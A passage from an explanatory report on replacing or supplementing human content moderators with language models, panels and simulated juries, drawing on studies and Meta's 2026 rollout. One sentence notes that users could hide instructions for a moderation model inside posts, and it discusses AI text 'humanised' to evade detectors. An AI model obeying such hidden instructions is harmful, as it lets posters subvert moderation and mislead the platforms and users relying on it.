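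Pangram made fewer mistakes than any single reader but more than the panel of five. If the readers' errors were independent, an average panel of three would have made about six mistakes, which suggests that Pangram was roughly as accurate as a panel of three frequent users. The difference between one mistake and five or six could be due to chance, so Pangram might match a larger panel.

Other detectors did much worse on AI articles written to sound human. The panel detected all of these articles, while GPTZero, another commercial product, detected 47% and the open-source detector Binoculars detected 7%.

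The majority vote also protected the panel from one member's failure. One frequent user found between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanised ones. This reader relied too much on informal language as a sign of human writing. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* examines methods that drop people who performed poorly in training. A platform that tested raters to avoid failures like this one would need to keep testing them as the material changes, because this reader would have passed any test based on the first three batches.

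A larger group of inexperienced readers would not have been a practical substitute. They were right about 52.5% of the time, so it would take about a thousand of them to match the 95% accuracy of one frequent user on the same batch, even if their errors were independent. Their errors probably weren't independent, because many of them made the same wrong assumptions, such as that a neutral tone or unusual words meant that AI had written the text. With only four such readers and 60 articles, we also can't rule out that they had no ability to detect AI writing, in which case no number of them would be enough.

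Russell and colleagues also tried to transfer the readers' knowledge to a language model by compiling a guide from the readers' explanations and including it in a prompt. With the guide and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o identified all of the ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 3% of the humanised ones, so the guide did not reproduce the readers' skill.

The panel cost $10 per article, at $2 per reader. That could be reasonable for checking an accusation of plagiarism, but not for checking every post on a large platform. The study covered only English nonfiction of under 1,000 words. Its AI models date from 2024, and the results on o1-pro show that a reader who is good at detecting text from older models can fail with a new one. The panel's near-perfect score may therefore not hold for current models.

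### Why pooling helped some panels more than others

| Task | One person | Pooled people | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, spring 2026, in points relative to the professional team | −2.4 (estimated) | 0 (10 people) | −4.5 (one bot), −1.25 (10 bots) |
| Hard diagnoses | 36% | Not tested | 83% |
| Any new arrest | 62% | 67% (20 people) | 65% |
| AI-written articles | 91% | 99.7% (5 people) | 98% |

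Five readers gained almost nine percentage points from pooling, while twenty people predicting arrests gained only five. The readers had more to gain because the articles contained enough evidence to reach the right answer, and different people noticed different parts of it. A short description of a defendant contains little information about whether they will be arrested in the next two years. A statistical model that Lin and colleagues trained on the same few facts reached only 68%, so the pooled workers were already close to the best anyone could do with that information.

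A low score for a large panel can therefore mean either that its members share errors or that nobody could do much better with the evidence available. Training a model on the same information is one way to tell. If the model does much better, as it did when participants had detailed information about people on probation, the panel failed to use evidence it had.

Skill mattered more than group size in forecasting and in detecting AI text. The ten best bots did much better than the full set of 274, and five experienced readers detected AI text better than a large group of inexperienced readers probably could. The arrest experiments did not include professionals, but Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. Those professionals seldom find out whether their predictions were right, so they may have learned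 little about their mistakes from years of practice.

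## Language models in place of human moderators

A moderator's decision to remove a post can't be checked against a later event, as a prediction can be checked against an arrest or an election result. Researchers who compare language models with working moderators therefore have to use someone's labels as the standard, and whose labels they choose can determine whether the models or the moderators look more accurate.

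### Google's raters as the standard

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested PaLM 2, a now-obsolete Google language model, on 50,000 English comments. Google's policy raters had labelled 40,000 of the comments as breaking one of four policies (10,000 per policy) and the other 10,000 as breaking none. In the most successful version, the model received the text of one policy, a new comment and five labelled examples of similar comments, and answered whether the new comment broke the policy.

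The researchers used the raters' labels as the standard, so they examined 100 disagreements between the model and the raters for each policy to find out which was right.

| Policy | Model agreed with raters | Disagreements where researchers sided with raters | Disagreements where researchers sided with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.1% | 43% | 49% |
| Violent extremism | 91.1% | 50% | 34% |
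| Harassment | 90.1% | 47% | 43% |
| Election misinformation | 98.2% | 52% | 43% |

In the remaining cases, the researchers could not decide without more context.

Applying these percentages to all the disagreements suggests that the model was wrong in about 3.5% of its decisions and the raters in about 3.1%, not counting comments that both got wrong. These estimates rest on the researchers' verdicts, which are a weak standard because the researchers had no training in the policies and, unlike the raters, could not see the discussion around each comment.

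Thomas and colleagues also cite an OpenAI blog post, which reported that GPT-4 performed nearly as well as reviewers with limited training but worse than experts. The post gave no details of the experiment.

The Google team recommended using models alongside people and tried this on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were unfounded. In a random sample of 2,700 items from the queue, the model could have cleared 41.5% while still sending raters 95.1% of the violations. If 10% of the sample broke a policy, the model would have cleared about 1,120 items, including about 13 violations.

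In a second pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a policy, and raters made the decisions. Their precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9 compared with the previous two weeks, but they did not work measurably faster. The raters had volunteered for the feature and there was no control group, so the highlighting may not explain the whole improvement.

### Videos and a senior reviewer

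*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models that can process both images and text. The task was brand safety, or keeping advertisements away from content the advertiser wants to avoid. The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and the reviewers judged up to the first minute of each. The videos covered three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

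| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer risky videos than the reviewers. However, its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 safe videos, compared with about 15 for the reviewers. In advertising, a wrong flag means someone loses an ad placement, but the same error rate would be much more serious if the system deleted videos.

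The reviewers' score is probably too high, because their labels became the reference labels unless a senior colleague changed them. The colleague checked only a sample, apparently after the reviewers had labelled it. A reviewer lost points only when the colleague noticed a mistake, while a model lost points whenever it differed from the final label. In one case, a reviewer failed to put a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter in the death category. All six models had classified it correctly, and the senior colleague corrected the label. A second reviewer who labelled the videos independently would have been a fairer benchmark.

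All four authors work for Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services to advertisers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the dataset, so others can repeat the comparison with newer models.

### Bluesky's moderation system

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its moderation labels public. Bluesky uses software to label pornography and graphic images, among other things, and human moderators to label threats, intolerance and rudeness. Two of the paper's authors labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but the team acknowledges that no expert moderators took part.

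On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. Bluesky had labelled only 12% of the unsafe posts but had no false positives. Gemini found 67% of the unsafe posts, though 45% of its flags were wrong. Only about 25 of the posts were unsafe, so these percentages are imprecise.

The result suggests that a model cheap enough to run on every post could find many violations that human moderators never see. It doesn't show that Gemini judges posts better than Bluesky's moderators do, because Gemini processed every post in the sample, whereas the moderators had probably never seen most of them.

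Majumdar and colleagues also tested 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations. They disagreed with Bluesky about 16% of these. Judging by its scores, Gemini flagged about two-thirds of the disputed posts. Either Gemini and Bluesky's system make some of the same mistakes, or the researchers were more lenient than Bluesky intends its policy to be. Labels from Bluesky's own policy staff would help settle this.

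Adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised their F1 scores by up to 25%. Bluesky's entire policy is about 3,000 words, while Meta's is about 26,000. In the Google study, PaLM 2 became less accurate when one prompt contained four policies, and its accuracy on election misinformation fell by almost 14 percentage points. Good results under Bluesky's policy may therefore not carry over to Meta's, although current models probably handle long instructions better.

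Tests on older public datasets provide less evidence about moderators. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) combined ten such datasets and reported F1 scores of 0.89 for their own model, 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard. The reference labels came from the original datasets, and some look wrong. For example, a remark about eating yellow snow as a child is labelled unsafe. Their model was also trained on other items from the same datasets, so it may have scored well partly by reproducing such labels. The paper recommends keeping people involved in moderation but did not measure how well people would have done.

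### Languages other than English

The Google study used only English comments in both the main test and the live pilots. About two-thirds of the videos in the brand-safety study were in other languages, and Levi and colleagues report that the models did worse on these but do not give separate scores. For example, every model put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Turk (2026) lists weaker performance in languages other than English as one reason few platforms let language models moderate independently.

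Human moderation can be weak in these languages too, especially if a platform employs few people who speak them. A model that does worse in one of these languages than in English could still be better than the human review available. Aswad, Carozza and two colleagues mention better moderation in such languages as a possible benefit of Meta's new AI systems in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. The four co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

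They write that Meta's systems can work in 98% of the languages people use online. Meta actually claims that the systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online. That is a much weaker claim, because most internet users speak a small share of the world's languages. Neither figure measures how accurate the systems are in any particular language.

### Meta's programme in 2026

In 2025, Meta said that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). On 19 March 2026, Meta announced plans in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* to introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and to rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. People would continue to make the most serious decisions, such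 as whether to restore a disabled account or report a user to the police.

In early tests, the AI systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta did not say how many of its thousands of contractors would lose their jobs.

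By June, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this change to 2025, but 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026.

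Meta reportedly planned to raise the share above 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). The Financial Times' sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the systems were more accurate.

Contractors lost work first, because Meta did not renew some of their employers' contracts. Meta had also announced in the spring that it would lay off about 10% of its own workforce, but that figure covers the whole company. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta ended a contract in February, which left more than 1,000 people in Kenya without work, though they were annotators rather than moderators.

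Some people who have worked for Meta think the company is removing too many reviewers. In September, a former trainer said that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). In November, current employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. Dupré reports that they said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed acceptable posts. Users also found it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

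In November, Meta denied that its moderation was failing. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures in June, so either the results had not changed in five months or these were the same tests. By June, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta did not say in the November statement which model produced the figures.

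Employees who handle complaints mostly see mistakes, so their accounts can't establish an error rate. The employees could still be right about the problems they describe. A system can make fewer mistakes than people on average but more on posts that require knowledge of a particular language or culture.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 removals and 100 are wrong, so they remove 900 real violations. An AI system that finds 10% more real violations would remove 990.

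If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%. The system would then make about 1,084 removals (990 / 0.913), about 94 of them wrong. The number of wrongful removals would fall by only about 6%, because the system removes more posts than the reviewers did.

The phrase could also refer to the number of wrongful removals, which would fall from 100 to 87, or to all mistakes, including violations that stay up. Suppose 1,200 of the posts were violations, so the reviewers missed 300 and made 400 mistakes in total. The AI system would miss 210. If it made 13% fewer mistakes overall, it would make 348, of which 138 would be wrongful removals.

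| What the 13% refers to | Violations removed | Violations missed | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, for comparison | 900 | 300 | 100 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 990 | 210 | 94 |
| Number of wrongful removals | 990 | 210 | 87 |
| All mistakes, including missed violations | 990 | 210 | 138 |

Under the last interpretation, the system would make 38% more wrongful removals than people and still make fewer mistakes overall. Meta's reference to "enforcing" suggests it meant wrongful removals, but the statement is too short to be sure.

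The example also assumes that people and the AI system judge the same posts. If Meta used the system to review twice as many posts of the same kind, wrongful removals would rise from 94 to almost 190.

An error share of 10% is close to the figure Meta has published for all its removals. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports that Meta counted at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Reducing these errors by 6% would spare about three million posts a quarter. But these totals presumably include removals by software, so they don't show how often human reviewers were wrong.

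The averages are much less impressive than the results from March. If sexual solicitation made up a tenth of all violations, finding twice as much of it would raise the total found by 10% even if the AI systems found no more violations of any other kind. The real share is unknown, and the March results may come from different tests. Still, since the average is modest despite such a large gain in one area, the systems could be doing worse than people under some policies.

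The same applies to languages. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 10% of decisions in every language, while an AI system is wrong in 8% of decisions in the languages that account for 90% of the work and 15% in the others. The system's overall error rate is 8.7%, 13% lower than the reviewers', but people who post in the less common languages face 50% more mistakes than they would with human reviewers. Meta's statement gives no breakdown by language or policy.

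It also does not say who decided what counted as a mistake. The reference labels may have come from the experienced reviewers whose decisions Meta uses to test new systems. That would be a reasonable standard if they labelled the posts independently. However, The Decoder reports that the models learned from reviewers' past decisions, and heise online adds that these included decisions on appeals. If the experienced reviewers share some errors with the people whose decisions trained the models, the test would count those errors as correct answers.

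Meta also doesn't disclose how much expertise the human reviewers had. A new contractor with a few seconds per post is much easier to beat than a specialist with time to investigate. Nor does Meta say how many people judged each post, which could change the conclusion. Suppose one reviewer is wrong about 10% of posts and the AI system about 8.7%. If reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three would be wrong about only 2.8%, roughly a third of the system's error rate. If all reviewers make the same mistakes, a panel of any size would still be wrong about 10%, and the system would be more accurate.

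The statement also omits the size of the tests. With 1,000 decisions on each side, the difference between 10% and 8.7% could easily be due to chance. A difference of that size would require roughly 4,000 decisions on each side to be statistically significant. Meta could easily collect that many overall, but doing so for every policy in every language would be harder. Aswad and colleagues had urged the company in March to publish its test results and show how the systems perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

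### The case for replacement

Language models can apply a policy more consistently than a large workforce. Thomas and colleagues point out that two raters may judge the same content differently, especially while adjusting to a policy change. A platform can give a model the new policy immediately and set it to return its most likely answer, so identical posts receive the same decision. In the Bluesky study, 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it received.

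Models are also fast. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, processed about 49 Bluesky posts a minute with the full policy in its prompt. Speed matters most for scams and threats, which can harm people before a human moderator reviews them.

Perhaps the best argument for replacing human moderators is that it would spare them from looking at disturbing material all day. Levi and colleagues cite research on the psychological harm this work does, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over. In the Google study, a platform that accepted a precision of 95% could have let PaLM 2 act on 82.5% of the extremist comments and 60.6% of the hate speech without a person reading them. At a precision of 99%, this fell to 41.5% for extremism, and the model could not reach that precision for hate speech at all. Part of the difference may be due to errors in the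 raters' labels, but a platform would still have to weigh its reviewers' wellbeing against the harm to users whose posts it removed by mistake.

Automation also shifts some of the exposure to harmful material onto other workers, who must label it to train and test the models. A 2023 Time investigation, cited by RMIT, found that contractors in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling extreme content to train an earlier version of ChatGPT.

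### The case against

A model's consistency is harmful when its answer is wrong. If a human moderator misunderstands a slang term, the mistake affects the posts they review, and colleagues may handle similar posts correctly. A model with the same misunderstanding could remove every post that uses the term. The model would probably repeat the error on appeal, so Thomas and colleagues advise against sending appeals back to it.

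People can also exploit a model's weaknesses on a large scale. They might hide instructions for the model in a post, or surround a threat with harmless text. PaLM 2 was less accurate on longer comments, even though nobody had written them to deceive it.

Many decisions depend on information outside the post. A reply may be an insult or a joke depending on the conversation, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignored this context. Aswad and colleagues say that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. Human moderators have these problems too, especially when they have only a few seconds to decide, but they can pass a difficult case to a colleague who knows more.

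Turk objects that a written policy in a prompt does not completely determine what a model will do, a problem that would remain even if models became more accurate. In the Bluesky study, for example, Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, received the same policy but sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. When two of the researchers reviewed these cases, they agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time. A platform that switches models may therefore change what its users can say even if its rules stay the same.

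Replacing reviewers can also be hard to reverse. Experienced moderators correct the models' mistakes and provide the labels used to test whether a new model is an improvement. If a platform lets most of them go and later finds that its tests were misleading, it will have to recruit and train new people before it can measure the problem properly.

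## Panel review for disputed posts

A platform can also keep its moderators and vary how many of them judge each post. On most posts, a second moderator would make the same decision as the first, so the platform could leave those to one person or a classifier and ask several people to judge the posts on which moderators would probably disagree.

Sending only some posts to a panel takes far fewer reviews than sending them all. If 10% of posts go to three people and the rest go to one, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 reviews per post. A team that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need 12,000 reviews instead of 30,000, and fewer still if the third person votes only when the first two differ. However, it is hard to pick the right 10% when only one moderator has seen each post.

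### Predicting disagreement

*Venire* describes a tool for Reddit communities, where volunteer moderators usually decide alone. Any moderator can send a comment to a panel, and the comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. Moderators don't see earlier votes before casting their own. A model recommends which comments need a panel.

Moderation logs rarely contain more than one decision per comment, so a model can't easily learn from them which comments cause disagreement. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how each moderator would decide. The model receives the comment along with a code that identifies the moderator, and learns that person's habits from their past decisions. For a new comment, it predicts every moderator's decision. These predictions give the share of the team that would remove the comment and the chance that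 two randomly chosen moderators would disagree.

The team tested this on 107,620 social media comments that five people had each rated for toxicity, and then on a smaller dataset that was closer to real moderation. For the second, 34 crowd workers applied a rule against rudeness and hostility used by r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their views. Only one worker labelled each of the 3,280 training comments, as in a moderation log. The researchers planned to collect seven labels for each of the 200 test comments, so that they could compare one worker with six others, but collected ten because of a technical fault.

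Workers also guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree about each test comment, and earned 10 cents for every correct guess. The workers and the model were each right 62% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments were disputed, so someone who always guessed "agreement" would have been right 61% of the time. The model found 46% of the disputed comments and the workers found 40%. About half of the comments each flagged as disputed were not disputed.

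The model's predictions were still better than chance. Given one disputed and one undisputed comment, it rated the disputed one as more contentious 63% of the time.

### Which posts benefit from a panel

The researchers then used the test labels to simulate moderation. One randomly chosen person made the first decision on each comment. A routing rule sent some comments to a second person, and to a third if the first two disagreed. The researchers measured consistency by how often the final decision matched the majority view of all the people who had labelled the comment.

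Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels did not seem to make decisions more consistent. If 55% of moderators would remove a post, a single moderator sides with the majority 55% of the time, and a panel of three does so 57% of the time. If 80% would remove it, a panel of three sides with the majority 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single moderator. A panel of three helps most when just under 80% of moderators agree, and does not help when they are evenly split.

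A better rule was to call a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. On the toxicity data, sending just over 30% of comments to panels under this rule gave about the same consistency as sending all of them. The r/ChangeMyView comments needed panels about 60% of the time to match that result. At those rates, the average number of reviews per comment could reach 1.6 and 2.2 respectively, well above the 1.2 in the opening example.

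Routing comments by predicted disagreement found more disputes than choosing them at random. This can help a team find where its rules are unclear, even if the outcome of each vote is still close to chance.

### What a weak predictor misses

Suppose a team receives 1,000 posts. All its moderators agree on 900 of them and split 70–30 on each of the other 100. A panel asks a third moderator only when the first two disagree. The table shows how many decisions go against the majority of the whole team.

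| Who reviews the posts | Reviews | Decisions against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator for every post | 1,000 | 30 |
| Panels for exactly the 100 disputed posts | 1,142 | 22 |
| Panels for posts that a model predicts will be disputed | 1,319 | 26 |
| Panels when the first decision conflicts with the predicted majority | 1,267 | 20 |
| Panels for every post | 2,042 | 22 |

The third row uses the model's error rates from the r/ChangeMyView test. The model sends 46 of the disputed posts to panels and leaves 54 with a single moderator. It also sends 254 clear posts to panels, because clear posts are much more common here than in the test. The team gets half the benefit of perfect routing and does more than twice as much extra work. The model's selection prevents four decisions against the majority, while choosing 300 posts at random would prevent two or three.

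The fourth row assumes that the model predicts the majority correctly for 77% of posts, as it did in the test. This rule can do slightly better than universal panels because it flags about 23 of the 30 first decisions that went against the majority on the 100 disputed posts, but only about 16 of the 70 that matched it. The model would probably be less accurate on disputed posts. If it were right about only 60% of them, 24 decisions would go against the majority.

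A log with only one decision per post doesn't show which disputes were missed, so retraining the model on that log won't correct the mistake. A platform could estimate how many disputes it misses by also sending a small random sample of posts to panels.

### When a model and a moderator disagree

Thomas and colleagues propose a related design in which a language model and a person both judge each post. If they disagree and the model is confident enough, the post goes to one or more additional people. The people decide by majority vote, and the model's judgement is not counted. A platform worried about missed violations could limit the extra reviews to posts that the person kept and the model would have removed. If wrongful removals were the bigger concern, it could review only posts that the person removed and the model would have kept.

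In the Google test, PaLM 2 disagreed with the raters on about 9% of the hate speech comments. Sending each of these to two more people would bring the average to at most 1.18 human reviews per comment. The model's judgement adds little to the cost, since Thomas and colleagues estimate that a human rating costs roughly 100 times as much as a model's.

This design can't catch a post that the model and the moderator misjudge in the same way, because nobody else reviews it.

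### How moderators used the tool

Six moderators tried the Reddit tool in a sandbox, judging real comments from r/ChangeMyView as if they had just joined its team. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered a panel when the model's predictions conflicted with their own decision, but only two did so because it predicted a split. In the simulations, too, calling a panel over such conflicts had worked better than calling one over predicted splits.

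Four of the six also used the model to decide not to convene a panel. If its prediction matched their own judgement, they went ahead alone, usually to save their colleagues work. This is sensible if the model is accurate, but a prediction that is wrong in the same way as the moderator would give false reassurance. Moderators also found the predictions useful for learning an unfamiliar community's norms, and one described the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions".

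In earlier interviews with eight moderators, several worried about the extra work, and three thought panels would delay decisions. One pointed out that after three days a decision on a post hardly matters. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so that the first decision could take effect immediately. A third moderator, who had a full-time job and a child, doubted that consensus was always worth the effort. Paid moderators might feel differently, though their employer would still have to pay for their time.

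### Whether people accept a panel's decision

Panels might also make decisions easier for users to accept. Fan and Zhang (2020) tested "digital juries", groups of users who decide moderation cases, with 82 people serving in groups of six. Participants experienced a blind vote, a vote after at least four minutes of discussion, and a decision by the platform in which they had no say. They rated the juries higher on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. Fifty-five percent liked the platform's decision least, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding or advisory.

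People who have just served on a jury may think better of juries than other users do. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) instead surveyed bystanders, showing each of 93 US Facebook users four decisions about contentious posts. The researchers chose at random whether each post stayed up and whether to attribute the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. They combined participants' answers to five questions, on matters such as trust and fairness, into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

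| Process | Legitimacy compared with the average process | Chosen as most trustworthy | Chosen as most impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.1 | 41% | 28% |
| Paid contractor | +0.1 | 14% | 9% |
| Jury of users | −0.6 | 28% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.7 | 30% | 51% |

Pan and colleagues expected juries to score higher than experts, but experts scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The 1.0-point gap between experts and contractors was not statistically significant. In their written answers, 42% of participants supported the idea that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators, so the number of reviewers seemed to matter to them as well as expertise.

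Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step towards agreement on a five-point scale added 1.9 points, about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel. The difference between full disagreement and full agreement was about 7.4 points. This limits what any panel can achieve on a disputed post, because many users will dislike the outcome whoever decides. But the study may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers deliberately chose posts that divided people.

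Martel, Berinsky and colleagues ran a much larger follow-up with 3,000 Americans, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025). They asked participants to imagine disagreeing with a decision about misleading content and to rate the legitimacy of different decision-makers from 1 to 7. The groups of three in the table did not discuss their decisions.

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy |
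|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three lay people from a politically balanced group | 3.6 |
| Three lay people from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty representative lay people who passed a knowledge test and discussed the content | 4.2 |

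The follow-up confirms that people prefer experts to both lay juries and algorithms, but also shows that a platform can close the gap between lay juries and experts. A larger jury, a knowledge test and discussion each raised people's ratings of lay juries, though increasing the jury from 30 people to 3,000 brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the opposite.

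These results give limited support to panels of ordinary moderators. Martel and colleagues did not test a trained moderator working alone, so they could not measure what two extra moderators would add. The survey also described the algorithm only in general terms, and attitudes may have changed since 2023 as people have become more familiar with language models.

Discussion has drawbacks too. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* describes an experiment in which jurors' pseudonyms were changed so that the same group could judge similar cases again without realising it had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. Combining opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent. A blind vote, as in the Reddit tool, keeps moderators' judgements independent but may lose some of the acceptance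 and repeatability that discussion brings.

Some platforms already use juries of their own users. *Digital Jurors* (2025) examines blind voting by users of the Chinese platforms Douyin and Weibo. In *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, Micek and Solovey (2024) built a jury system and compared it with Reddit's usual moderators. Americans used political feeds moderated by one system or the other for two weeks, and their opinions of the content did not differ significantly between the systems. This suggests that juries need not make a feed noticeably worse, but it doesn't show that the two systems were equally good. The jurors considered the jury system fair.

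### Simulated juries

A platform could avoid the cost of convening a panel by predicting how its members would vote. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets the operator specify the characteristics of twelve jurors, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws many matching juries from the people who labelled its training data. It predicts each juror's rating of a new comment, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of these averages. The operator can also see how often other juries of the same composition would have decided differently.

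Gordon and colleagues trained the model on the toxicity dataset that the Reddit researchers later used. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given people's demographic groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for only about a third of the improvement, and individual habits for the rest.

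The improvement was greatest for groups that the standard classifier had represented poorly. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury system. For the average rating of ten people, the standard classifier's error was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the jury system.

Sixteen moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, designed juries for a hypothetical platform. The proportion of non-White members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% White, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jurors has practical consequences, but not that the new classifications were better. An operator could just as easily choose a jury that ignores the people whom abusive posts target.

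Simulated jurors are also less independent than real ones. Taking the median protects the result from a few badly predicted jurors, but much less from a mistake the model makes for all twelve. The simulation also leaves out discussion, which might have changed some jurors' minds.

A general language model could simulate jurors without any labels from real ones, but it may misrepresent them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations more than what members of those groups wrote. In one example, GPT-4's answer about immigration as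 a person with impaired vision focused on being unable to see crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data, which rarely identifies an author's group but often contains other people's descriptions of that group. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which hides differences within a group. These criticisms apply less directly to jury learning, because its simulated jurors are based on labels from real, identified people.

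The evidence is also weaker for moderation than for open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues found no such misrepresentation on tasks such as judging whether a comment was toxic, because the assigned identity barely changed the answers. They tested models from 2023, so current models may behave differently. Before using simulated jurors, a platform could ask real members of each group to label a sample of posts and compare their labels with the predictions.

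## When the evidence justifies replacing a single moderator

A platform that lets one moderator decide whether a post stays up has already accepted some rate of error. Suppose a second moderator independently judges the same posts, and a classifier predicts the second moderator's decisions better than the first moderator does. If the platform was satisfied with the first moderator, it seems to have no reason to reject the classifier. Resnick and colleagues discuss this kind of replacement as one use of rater equivalence.

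The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which may be false: that one moderator was good enough to begin with, that a second moderator is a fair standard, and that nothing else about the moderator and the classifier matters as much as their scores.

### Whether one moderator was good enough

Platforms often rely on one moderator per post because two would cost twice as much, so the practice isn't evidence that one is reliable. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a May 2023 video in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials should be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times. One reviewer found a violation, another did not, and policy specialists then decided to leave the video up. With a single reviewer, the outcome would have depended on which of the two received it.

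Moderators can also pass hard cases to someone else. If they send 5% of posts to specialists, the classifier should be able to send 5% too for the test to be fair. If a classifier already makes some of the decisions, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the new system with that classifier.

Disagreement among moderators makes the test easier to pass. When two moderators split on a yes-or-no decision, neither gets a point for matching the other, but the classifier always matches one of them and so gains half a point on average. When they agree, the classifier either ties with them or loses a full point by contradicting them. The classifier therefore matches a moderator better than another moderator would if the posts where it contradicts both moderators number fewer than half of those where the moderators split.

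At the 23% disagreement rate in the Reddit experiment, two moderators would disagree on 230 of 1,000 comments. A classifier would therefore beat a single moderator if it contradicted them on fewer than 115 of the 770 comments where they agreed. If clearer rules halved the disagreements, that limit would fall to about 57. A platform that relied only on this comparison would therefore find it easiest to automate the policies with the least clear rules.

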